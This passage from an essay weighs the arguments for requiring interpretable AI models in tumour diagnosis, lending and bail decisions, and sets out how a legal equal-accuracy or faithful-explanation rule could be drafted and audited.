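The third premise is too strong, since the bank can give Dana a true counterfactual without understanding how the network works. Whether the second premise holds depends on the case. A biopsy can show that the network was wrong about the tumour, regardless of what it detected in the scan. Dana can't prove that she would have repaid a loan she never got, but she can correct a false entry in her file if she knows that it affected the decision. The defendant is in the worst position, because he can't show from jail that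 he would have stayed out of trouble and can only challenge the grounds for the prediction.

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) makes a broader argument based on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People who can't avoid a powerful institution need to be able to influence its rules, plan their lives around them and get mistakes corrected. They can't do these things well without explanations, so they have a right to them, as long as the drawbacks are tolerable.

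Vredenburgh thinks that naming the factor behind a decision is often not enough. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal regulator. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, so Vredenburgh wants the employer to say why it considers the factor relevant. American credit law doesn't require this of banks, which can write "length of employment" without explaining why it matters.

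Sometimes it is enough to explain the general method rather than one person's case. An Australian government program looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose somebody earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The program would count $1,000 in every fortnight and so treat benefits paid during the months without work as a debt. Once campaigners publicized the method, people could see what had gone wrong and dispute their debts. But this worked because the method was simple enough to state in a sentence.

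Vredenburgh would let an institution use a complex model and explain it with simpler rules, and she wants free experts to help people use the explanations. The simpler rules are the weakest part of her proposal, because she also says that false explanations are useless or harmful, and simplified accounts of a network are often false. Where no simple account is accurate enough, she thinks the right to explanation rules out any system that imposes serious harms or withholds things people are entitled to, and leaves them no chance to learn how to meet its rules. That would probably cover bail, and perhaps Dana's loan, since Vredenburgh says American law treats credit as an entitlement. It has little to do with the scan, because nobody can plan their behaviour around having a tumour.

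Planning is also of limited use to the defendant. One readable rule list for the COMPAS data predicts an arrest for any man aged 18 to 20, and a 19-year-old can't change his age. But knowing the rule would let his lawyer argue that a court shouldn't jail somebody for being 19.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject most versions of this right as unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or worse than other ways of protecting people. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to expose an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Nobody knows how rare they are, though, because experiments on explanations haven't measured how many refused applicants overturn a mistake.

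### What the state owes a defendant

The state may owe people more explanation than a bank does. If a government uses force against somebody, it should be able to justify this to them, and it can't do so on grounds that its own officials don't know. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarizes a related argument by the philosopher Seth Lazar. He holds that the public must be able to know about and challenge the use of governing power, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible.

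An official could answer that the state has to justify only its choice of tool. A judge, for example, might tell the defendant that the tool predicts new arrests better than judges do, and point to published error rates. Karlan and Kugelberg add that governments already base policy on social and natural science, and they see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions.

That comparison works better for general policies than for decisions about jail. An economic forecast behind a tax affects everybody, and voters can remove the government that relied on it, whereas a risk score singles out one person. The judge could tell every defendant that the tool is usually right, including those whose scores are wrong.

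So this argument is strong for bail, but it hardly applies to the scan, since the patient can refuse treatment. It applies to a private bank only if one agrees with Vredenburgh that people can't, in practice, avoid some private institutions.

### Errors that a good test score hides

Another argument for readable models is that experts can spot dangerous patterns in them that testing can miss. Test data usually come from the same source as the training data and have the same faults, so a model that has learned such a pattern can still score well. The standard example is the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk.

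Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, draws a different lesson from that example. In his view, the model correctly predicted who was likely to die given the usual treatment, which was the prediction its data could support. The mistake would have been to use that prediction for a different purpose, such as deciding who could safely go home. London proposes specifying which decision a system may inform and testing it on exactly that decision.

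He is right that the model had not miscalculated. But the researchers noticed the danger because they could read the rule about asthma. Testing the model by sending home the patients it rated as low-risk could have killed some of them before anyone found the problem.

This argument applies to all three cases and doesn't depend on what patients or applicants can understand. It supports readable models specifically, while the arguments about contesting and planning often support only a duty to give reasons. But it relies on experts reading the model carefully, and in the apartment experiments people missed an error even with the formula in front of them.

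### Hinton's surgeon

In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, asked people on Twitter to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90% but can't explain how it works. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

The human cures 800 of 1,000 patients and the AI cures 900. A ban would mean 100 fewer cures, and an explanation would have to be extremely valuable to make up for that.

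Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, cites a real system with a similar advantage, which monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest and is 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators. Robbins argues that it can't do harm, since someone whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without it. In a footnote, he worries that operators may stop listening for signs themselves and assume all is well when the software gives no alert.

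Hinton's argument needs the 90% to hold for the patients who will actually have the operation. Suppose the AI surgeon was tested at a hospital where 80% of patients had early tumours, while the human's rate comes from ordinary patients, of whom only 40% do. The cure rates might look like this:

| | Early tumours | Advanced tumours | Test hospital | Ordinary patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI surgeon | 95% | 70% | 90% | 80% |
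| Human surgeon | 89% | 74% | 86% | 80% |

Both of Hinton's figures are still correct, but the AI no longer has an advantage, because each surgeon would cure 800 of 1,000 ordinary patients. The best plan is to send the 400 early cases to the AI and the 600 advanced ones to the human, which would cure 380 + 444 = 824 patients. Banning the AI would then mean 24 fewer cures instead of 100 fewer.

The hospital can discover this by sorting the results by stage, without looking inside the AI. Sorting wouldn't work if the important difference were something nobody had recorded, such as the type of scanner. With a readable model, people might see that it relied on the scanner. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers opacity a problem in medicine partly because it can undermine efforts to ensure that a model works on new patients. But a trial on the hospital's own patients would also show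 whether the AI did worse there, even if it didn't show why.

Hinton also leaves out a third option, an interpretable machine. If it cured 890 patients and the black box cured 900, a law requiring the interpretable machine would mean ten fewer cures. If both cured 900, the law would not reduce the number of cures. The thought experiment is a good argument against banning a black box that is clearly better than every alternative, but it is not an argument against the equal-accuracy rule.

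### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London gives a more general defence of black boxes in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. They could rely on these drugs because patients got better. Treatments based on plausible explanations have done serious harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because they believed this made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed more cancer than the control group and died at a higher rate.

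London concludes that doctors should judge a diagnostic system by its tested results, as they judge a drug. He says a general preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless firm evidence shows that their benefits outweigh the loss of accuracy.

He wants developers to test a system on data from varied settings, compare it with normal care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it once it is in use. A network that has only scored well on stored scans wouldn't meet this standard. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, object that patients benefit only if they and their doctors interpret the output properly, so a preference for accurate black boxes could be a lethal prejudice too. A trial that measured patients' health would settle whether a given system benefits them, because it would include the effects of whatever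 doctors did with the output.

The comparison with drugs works less well outside medicine. A drug trial measures something the patient wants. A bank's model predicts the bank's losses, and even perfect predictions wouldn't show that the bank had treated Dana fairly. The bank could at least test its model by lending to a random sample of the people the model rejects and seeing who repays. To run the same test, a court would have to release a random sample of the defendants its tool rates as dangerous, which few judges would agree to. Even then, new arrests would partly reflect where the police patrol.

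In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026), the philosopher Stefan Buijsman argues that good test results are not sufficient. I think London has the better argument about the tumour scan, provided the hospital has run the trials he asks for.

### Are human reasons any better?

A ban on black boxes may look unfair because human decision-makers are opaque too. Hill rejects this line of thought in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, where he sets it out in two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to complain that these systems should be more transparent.

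In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues respond in part to a committee of Britain's House of Lords, which wanted no AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives to be used unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". Zerilli and colleagues point out that people can't meet that standard. A loan officer may form a view of an applicant in the first few seconds, based on their clothes. A judge may decide what outcome would be fair and then look for a legal justification. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness is believable, and hostile publicity seems to influence judges about as much as jurors.

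They still support a right to explanation, but they want it to require only what a good human decision-maker would offer, such as the main factors and their weights, or a change that would have altered the result.

One reply is that the opacity of human decisions is a reason to improve them, not to accept more opacity. The reasons people give are also useful, even when they don't describe how they reached the decision. If a judge denies bail and cites two missed court dates, the defence can check that claim, and the judge would have to explain treating the next defendant with two missed dates differently. A lawyer can also question the judge's reasoning on appeal. The reasons given for a network's output don't commit anyone to anything unless the law requires an official to adopt them.

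People also have long experience of how other people go wrong, but they would not guess that a network could mistake a husky for a wolf because of snow in the photo. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, likewise defend a double standard and identify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people.

The most damaging reply to Zerilli and colleagues draws on their own concession. They would accept a stricter standard for machines that could do much better than people, but say that, as far as they know, nobody had claimed this about transparency. Interpretable models can be much more transparent than people. Dana can check every point in the bank's score, and no loan officer could explain a decision to her so completely. Where a points score predicts well enough, that is a good reason to expect more transparency from a machine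 than from a person.

### Testing for safety and fairness directly

Maya Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether people should want interpretability for its own sake. They usually want it as a means to something else, such as justified or non-discriminatory decisions, and it is only one way to get there. Lawmakers who start by demanding interpretability may overlook better ways to achieve those goals.

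This is often true. To find out whether the bank discriminates, a regulator could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's surname, or compare how often the model wrongly refuses people from different groups. Neither test requires anyone to understand the model, and people could miss a column that stands in for race even in a readable model. The legal scholar Hannah Louise Smith raises a similar doubt in the title of *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems of automated decision-making?* (2025).

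But a tester can only look for problems that somebody has thought of. Nobody had a reason to test for the asthma rule until the researchers read it. And Dana can't plan around a rule she doesn't know, so the bank can't let her plan without telling her the rule.

Two papers from 2026 develop Krishnan's idea of aiming at justification. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct, as distinct from how it reached the decision. They think this would do more than transparency to support fairness, planning and people's ability to contest decisions. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, also put justifiability ahead of explainability, and note the criticism that post-hoc explanations merely rationalize decisions.

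This standard is attractive for the tumour scan, because a biopsy that finds cancer justifies the diagnosis however the network arrived at it. But it can miss discrimination in the loan decision. If the bank's model had marked Dana down for her surname, the bank could still give her late payments as a sound justification for refusing her, even if someone with the same record and a different surname had gotten the loan.

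### Robbins's catch-22

Robbins's conclusion is stricter than Rudin's rule, even though he is often cited as an opponent of explainable AI. He would not allow machine learning at all for decisions that need to be explained. He argues that the need for an explanation comes from the decision, not from whoever or whatever makes it. Anyone who refuses a loan, for example, should be able to explain the refusal. But a law that required all AI systems to be explainable would block harmless uses, such as playing chess, where nobody needs an explanation.

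He bases this conclusion on a catch-22. An explanation is useful only if somebody can tell which considerations are acceptable. But if the bank already knows that debt is an acceptable reason and skin colour is not, it can write the acceptable reasons into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning.

The catch does not apply when machine learning produces a readable model. The bank may know that late payments and debt are fair considerations without knowing how much each should count, or whether a third late payment matters as much as the first. An EBM can learn this from past loans using only the columns that the bank allows, and the bank can then inspect the curves. Robbins's argument works against opaque machine learning, but he applies it to machine learning in general.

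He is also too relaxed about medicine. He thinks a network for detecting skin cancer needs no explanation, because a positive result only leads to a biopsy. But a negative result may lead to no biopsy, and if the network is wrong, the cancer keeps growing. He acknowledges that the system he describes works poorly on dark skin, and correctly calls this a failure of performance. The hospital can find such a failure by testing the network on those patients.

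### What changes without an accuracy gap?

The table shows how well each argument does in the three cases, and whether it depends on black boxes being more accurate.

| Argument | Needs an accuracy gap? | Tumour scan | Refused loan | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *For requiring explainability* | | | | |
| People must be able to contest decisions | No | Weak, as a biopsy can check the result | Strong, but true reasons may be enough | Strong |
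| People must be able to plan | No | Does not apply | Strong | Limited, as age and record are fixed |
| Public power must give reasons | No | Weak | Depends on whether people can avoid banks | Strong |
| Experts can find hidden errors | No | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| *Against* | | | | |
| Hinton's surgeon | Yes | Strong if the results hold for new patients | Limited by a small gap | Weak, as simple rules matched COMPAS |
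| London's untested theories and tested drugs | Only to show that a ban does harm | Strong after proper trials | Limited | Weak |
| Human reasons are opaque too | No | Fair | Weak if a points score works | Weak if a points score works |
| Safety and fairness can be tested directly | No | Strong | Good for groups, poor for one applicant | Good for groups, poor for one defendant |
| Robbins on decisions and deciders | No | Favours allowing a black box | Favours forbidding one | Favours forbidding one |

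None of the arguments for explainability depends on readable models being as accurate as black boxes. If they are less accurate, the arguments still count, but they have to outweigh the loss of accuracy. On the other side, Hinton's argument and London's charge of lethal prejudice both depend on readable models being less accurate. The remaining objections show at most that a readable model is unnecessary, which is a weak reason to resist one that predicts equally well. If it does, the burden of requiring it is mainly the work of building it and showing that it is as accurate.

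The case for a strict rule is therefore strongest for bail, because readable models have already performed as well as a tool that courts use. A black box is easiest to justify for the tumour scan, but even there a hospital should first check whether a readable model would be less accurate, since using named concepts did not reduce the knee X-ray model's accuracy.

Dana's loan is a harder case because the EBM may be slightly less accurate, which would hurt applicants as well as the bank. Suppose 1,000 people who would repay apply for a loan, and an EBM wrongly refuses 150 of them while a foundation model wrongly refuses 130. Requiring the EBM would then deny loans to 20 more people, none of whom would ever know that the requirement was the reason. On this measure, the requirement would break even if the EBM's readable reasons helped at least 20 more people get wrongful refusals overturned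 than the foundation model's explanations would have. That is about one in eight of the 150, and no study has yet measured whether it is realistic.

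## How could a legal design requirement be written?

If lawmakers decide to restrict which models the bank can use, they need a rule that a court can apply. They have to specify who must prove what and how a regulator can check it. Some proposals that sound strict would be easy to satisfy.

### A ban on systems that can't explain themselves

In 2018 the House of Lords committee on AI proposed banning any system that could substantially affect someone's life, unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take". For deep networks, this might mean waiting until researchers found a way to explain them. The committee also wanted regulators in some safety-critical fields to be able to insist on more transparent systems, even if they were less accurate.

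A developer would have to show that its system could explain itself, but the proposal doesn't tell a regulator what counts as a "full" or "satisfactory" explanation. If "full" means every step of the calculation, no deep network can pass. If "satisfactory" means that the recipient is satisfied, a language model that writes plausible letters would pass even if the letters were false.

The UK's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) warned that too much emphasis on transparency could deter the use of AI and deny patients an important part of their care. The health department said many diagnostic tools would rely on deep learning, and it preferred to "mitigate or bypass the black box problem" with counterfactuals and accounts of how much weight each input carries. This is a good argument against banning an accurate scan reader whose results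 doctors can check, but it has little relevance to credit scores.

### The equal-accuracy rule

Under Rudin's rule, as she worded it in 2018, nobody could use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one could match its "level of performance". An organisation that made or sold a black box despite such an alternative would be accountable, and Rudin suggests that selling it could count as a form of false advertising.

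Rudin's later statement on the US Senate's website, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, limits the rule to tabular data with uncertain outcomes. The rule would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. She would allow exceptions where a model is 100% accurate or people can easily check its results. This version would not cover the tumour scan, because the scan consists of pixels.

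A bank can show that it looked for an equally accurate readable model and failed to find one, but nobody can prove that none exists. The law therefore has to define both "equally accurate" and what counts as a good enough search.

### Is 80% equal to 81%?

Suppose the bank's points score is right about 1,600 of the 2,000 test loans (80%) and its neural network about 1,620 (81%). The difference is 20 people, but a different set of borrowers would have given slightly different results. If the bank had tested the two models on separate samples of 2,000, the standard error of the gap would be

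√(0.80 × 0.20/2000 + 0.81 × 0.19/2000) = 0.0125

The usual 95% range extends about twice that far in each direction, or 2.5 percentage points. The network could therefore be anywhere from 3.5 percentage points better than the points score to 1.5 worse.

Testing both models on the same loans measures the gap between them more precisely, because only the loans where exactly one model is right affect it. If there are *m* such loans, the standard error is roughly √*m*/2000.

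| Test | Only the network is right | Only the points score is right | Likely range of the network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | – | – | −1.5 to 3.5 points |
| Same loans, models often disagree | 110 | 90 | −0.4 to 2.4 points |
| Same loans, models rarely disagree | 40 | 20 | 0.2 to 1.8 points |

Suppose the law treats two models as equally accurate if they differ by no more than two points. In the middle row, the bank can't prove that its network is more than two points better, but a regulator couldn't prove that the gap is two points or less either, because it might be 2.4. Whoever has the burden of proof therefore loses, and if that is the regulator, the bank benefits from a small, inconclusive test. So it makes sense to put the burden on the bank, which holds the data.

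A small lender would struggle to meet that burden. If the models disagree on one loan in ten, testing 200 loans leaves an uncertainty of more than four percentage points either way. Reducing that to half a point takes about 15,000 loans, so small lenders would need to pool their records or rely on tests by the company that sold them the model.

### Choosing the margin

Without a margin, a bank with enough data could keep a black box because it was a tenth of a point better. The bank might have to use a model that makes noticeably more mistakes if the margin were wide.

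American discrimination law has faced a similar problem. A lender whose practice puts a group at a disadvantage can be liable if an alternative would meet the same business need with a smaller disparity. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, show that courts and agencies disagree about how good the alternative has to be. Some require it to be "equally effective", while others accept "comparably effective". They also differ on how much extra cost a company must bear. Black and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if their performance differs by no more than a threshold that depends on the context.

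A regulator writing a design rule could set a threshold for each type of decision before seeing any results, but it would also have to choose the performance measure. The network's 20 extra correct decisions might be 20 more good borrowers accepted or 20 more defaulters refused, and the bank and its applicants may value these differently. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) warns that judging alternatives only by business needs can leave consumers strictly worse off. Black and colleagues add that courts shouldn't simply accept a company's own definition of performance, because the company could add requirements until no alternative qualified.

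### Who has to search, and how hard?

In American discrimination cases, the person suing usually has to produce a less discriminatory alternative to the practice they are challenging. Black and colleagues think this is a mistake when the practice is an algorithm, because that person may lack the data, money and skills to find an alternative, while developers compare many models anyway. They want companies to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before using a model.

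They cite the lending company Upstart, which agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants. It then found alternative models that reduced the disparity and performed about as well, even though it hadn't explored every stage of development. A search for readable models could work the same way: the bank would be responsible for it, and an outsider could repeat it.

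The obvious way for the bank to cheat is to train one poor decision tree and claim that readable models don't work. A regulator could prevent this by publishing a list of methods to try, such as EBMs, optimized trees and points scores, with a minimum amount of tuning for each. The bank would also have to train these models on the same columns as the black box. The regulator would need size limits too, or a tree with 5,000 leaves might count as readable. These limits would have to vary by field.

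Rudin acknowledges that readable models can take more computing time and expertise to build, and that many organisations have nobody trained to build them. A small firm's software supplier could search for a readable model once for all its customers.

A challenger can cheat as well. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, point out that if no two applicants are identical, some rule will always have perfect accuracy on one set of records and no disparity on another, because it can memorise the right answers for the first set and accept everybody in the second. A small tree can't memorise 2,000 loans, but it can score well by chance. If a challenger tried 1,000 trees that were each truly 80% accurate, and their results were independent, the best would score about 83% on the test data.

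The remedy is to test the final models on records that neither side has seen. Laufer and colleagues note that a court usually has no such records, because the parties already have access to the data. A public testing body could withhold some records for this purpose. Rudin points out that the US standards agency NIST already tests face-recognition programs from anyone who submits one, and suggests that NIST test other kinds of algorithms too.

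But even secret test records leave out the people the bank refused, since the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. If the EBM would have accepted some of them, the test can't show whether accepting them would have been right.

### Trade secrets

Rudin's definition of a black box also covers secret points scores, so her rule could force a company to publish a simple formula that it makes money by licensing. She accepts this and suggests paying developers a lump sum for a model that they then release to the public. The R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* reports Levey and Hagemann's opposing argument that transparency requirements undermine intellectual property and competition.

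Companies also worry that people will game a published score. Rudin replies that in a well-designed score, people gain points by becoming better risks. That is true of paying bills on time, but less so of moving debt into a relative's name for a month. A law could require the bank's model to be readable but let the bank show the full formula only to the regulator. Bank staff and inspectors could then check it for errors, though Dana would still depend on the bank to tell her how to qualify.

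### What if the black boxes keep improving?

By the earlier estimate from TabArena, if an EBM has an AUC of 0.80, boosted trees would have about 0.81 and the best tabular foundation model about 0.83. If the law treated AUCs within 0.02 of each other as equal, the bank would have to choose the EBM over boosted trees, but it could use the foundation model.

If foundation models keep increasing their accuracy lead over interpretable models, the equal-accuracy rule will allow more black boxes without any change in its wording. People who care mainly about accurate decisions will see this as an advantage over a fixed ban. Lawmakers who think Dana should get a readable decision even at some loss of accuracy would have to set a wider margin and say openly how many extra mistakes they accept.

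Readable models may improve, so the law could require a new comparison every few years and whenever the bank replaces its model. Otherwise, a bank that passed once could keep using its black box long after a readable model had caught up.

### Reporting the gap instead

Rudin also offers a weaker rule, under which an organisation that introduces a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The organisation could still use the black box, but everyone could see how much accuracy it gained by doing so.

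The bank would only have to publish an honest comparison, which a regulator could check by rerunning it. Here too, the bank could make the readable models look bad. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this, but critics can't easily produce a better model without the bank's data, so the list of required methods would again be useful.

The reporting rule is cheaper than a ban, and it would show lawmakers how large the gap is in lenders' own files, which they can't learn from public benchmarks. They need that information before they can set a sensible margin.

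### Readable models in criminal justice

*The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) proposes a stricter rule for American criminal justice. The law would require AI to be interpretable and validated on adequate data in most cases where its output could help to investigate or convict somebody. The government would have to justify any exception with something close to a "compelling state interest", the demanding test that courts use for some limits on constitutional rights, and the defendant would not have to find an interpretable alternative. National security might justify an exception, as might a large advantage in accuracy that no interpretable model could match.

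Readable tools are already in use. A formula from New Mexico, for example, scores the risk of a new crime from 0 to 13. A 21-year-old who had another charge pending when arrested and has missed one court date in the past two years gets 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 points. A judge can see that the formula leaves out the seriousness of the current charge and consider it separately.

Short formulas also leave less room for data-entry errors. If clerks enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 7% of forms with seven items will contain an error. Rudin counts more than 130 factors in COMPAS. At the same rate, about 73% of its forms would contain an error, though the company says that most of those answers do not affect the risk score.

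Garrett and Rudin's best example of the harm of secrecy is a program that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse mixed DNA samples. It was ordinary software, but the office refused to disclose the code. After a federal judge ordered the code's release, experts found serious flaws and the office stopped using the program. A Pennsylvania court had refused a similar request about another program, reasoning that its developer couldn't sell the software if it were available for free. Garrett and Rudin answer that courts can order disclosure under seal, so the defence can examine the code without making it public.

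The proposal is harder to apply to face recognition, which starts from pixels. Garrett and Rudin think places without a readable system are right to stop using the technology, so their rule could amount to a ban. It may stop police from using a system that finds suspects more accurately than witnesses do, even where officers have to confirm every match with other evidence.

A readable formula also doesn't settle how many points should count as high risk. Under the First Step Act of 2018, the US government uses a risk tool to help decide when federal prisoners become eligible for release. Garrett and Rudin complain that neither the tool's developers nor the Justice Department justified the cut-offs. They blame the lack of a glass-box requirement, but a clear formula can still have an arbitrary cut-off, so the law would also have to require reasons for the cut-off.

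### True reasons from any kind of system

Another option is to allow any model, provided it was built to give faithful reasons for each decision. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, already advises organisations to plan for explanations when they design a system, in its guidance *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*. A law could turn this advice into a duty and require the developer to prove, before the bank uses the system, that its reasons are faithful.

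Counterfactuals would be the easiest reasons to check. A regulator could take 500 refused applications, make the change that each refusal letter describes, and run the model again. If the decision changed every time, the regulator could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of such letters were false.

A true counterfactual can leave out an important factor, so the regulator would also need to run the model with changes it chooses, such as a different district or surname. The regulator should use real files with small alterations, because a dishonest developer can train a model to behave well on artificial cases. The bank would have to keep a copy of every version of the model, because otherwise it could pass the test with one version and refuse Dana with another.

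This rule protects applicants without giving up the accuracy of the best black box. It does less for people looking for hidden errors, like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, because true answers about single cases don't reveal the whole model.

### Testing outcomes without a design duty

Lawmakers could also regulate results instead of design. The bank would have to show that its model works before using it, submit to audits and report its errors afterwards. In medicine, this could mean the kind of trial that London recommends. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* suggests that transparency may be only the first step towards trustworthy systems, and that some systems may also need assurance that they have certain properties.

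Regulators can audit only the systems they know exist. The Legal Futures article *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI* reports that another House of Lords committee recommended a mandatory register of algorithms used by the British public sector, with penalties for bodies that refused to comply. Washington State requires public agencies that use face recognition to publish accountability reports and tell defendants about its use before trial. Garrett and Rudin consider this a good model for validation but object that it still permits black boxes.

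The First Step Act requires researchers to validate the prison tool every year. In the report on one of these reviews, the tool's developers disclosed errors in its design, which suggests that regular testing can work. But by then the government was already using the tool on prisoners.

Monitoring is also slow to find problems that affect small groups. Suppose a model is right about 80% of people in a group, and the bank learns the outcome for 100 of them each year. After one year, the measured accuracy is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. Reducing this to two points would take about 15 years, and the bank will probably have replaced the model by then. Outcome tests are more useful for a model that reads medical scans, because biopsies and later illness reveal many of its mistakes.

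### Can the same rules cover language models?

Rudin limits her equal-accuracy rule to tabular data and names language generation as a task that benefits from complex models. But a bank could give a language model Dana's three facts and ask whether to lend to her. The data would still be tabular, so an EBM could match the language model's accuracy. A law that exempted language models as a type of software would exempt this lending decision too.

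The bank might instead give the model Dana's bank statements and emails. An EBM can't read those, so the bank could escape the rule by adding a few pages of text to every application. The law could close this loophole by defining the task by the decision, whatever the form of the data. The bank would then have to compare its system with one where a language model only extracts named facts from the text, such as the number of late payments, and an EBM makes the decision. The extraction would still be opaque, but Dana could check the facts against her own records.

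Requiring true reasons is also harder with language models, because their written reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer, as it did in the hint tests. Counterfactual tests would still be possible, but many language models can give different answers to the same question, so a regulator would have to run each case several times. The law would also have to define what counts as a changed decision.

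The company that makes a general-purpose model can't test it against an EBM for every decision its customers might use it to make. The duty should therefore fall on the bank, which knows it is deciding on loans and has the records to make the comparison. The bank would need a contract that prevents the supplier from changing the model without warning, because an update could invalidate the test. The rule would also have to cover a loan officer who pastes Dana's file into a chatbot and follows its advice, even if the bank never officially adopted the chatbot as a lending system.
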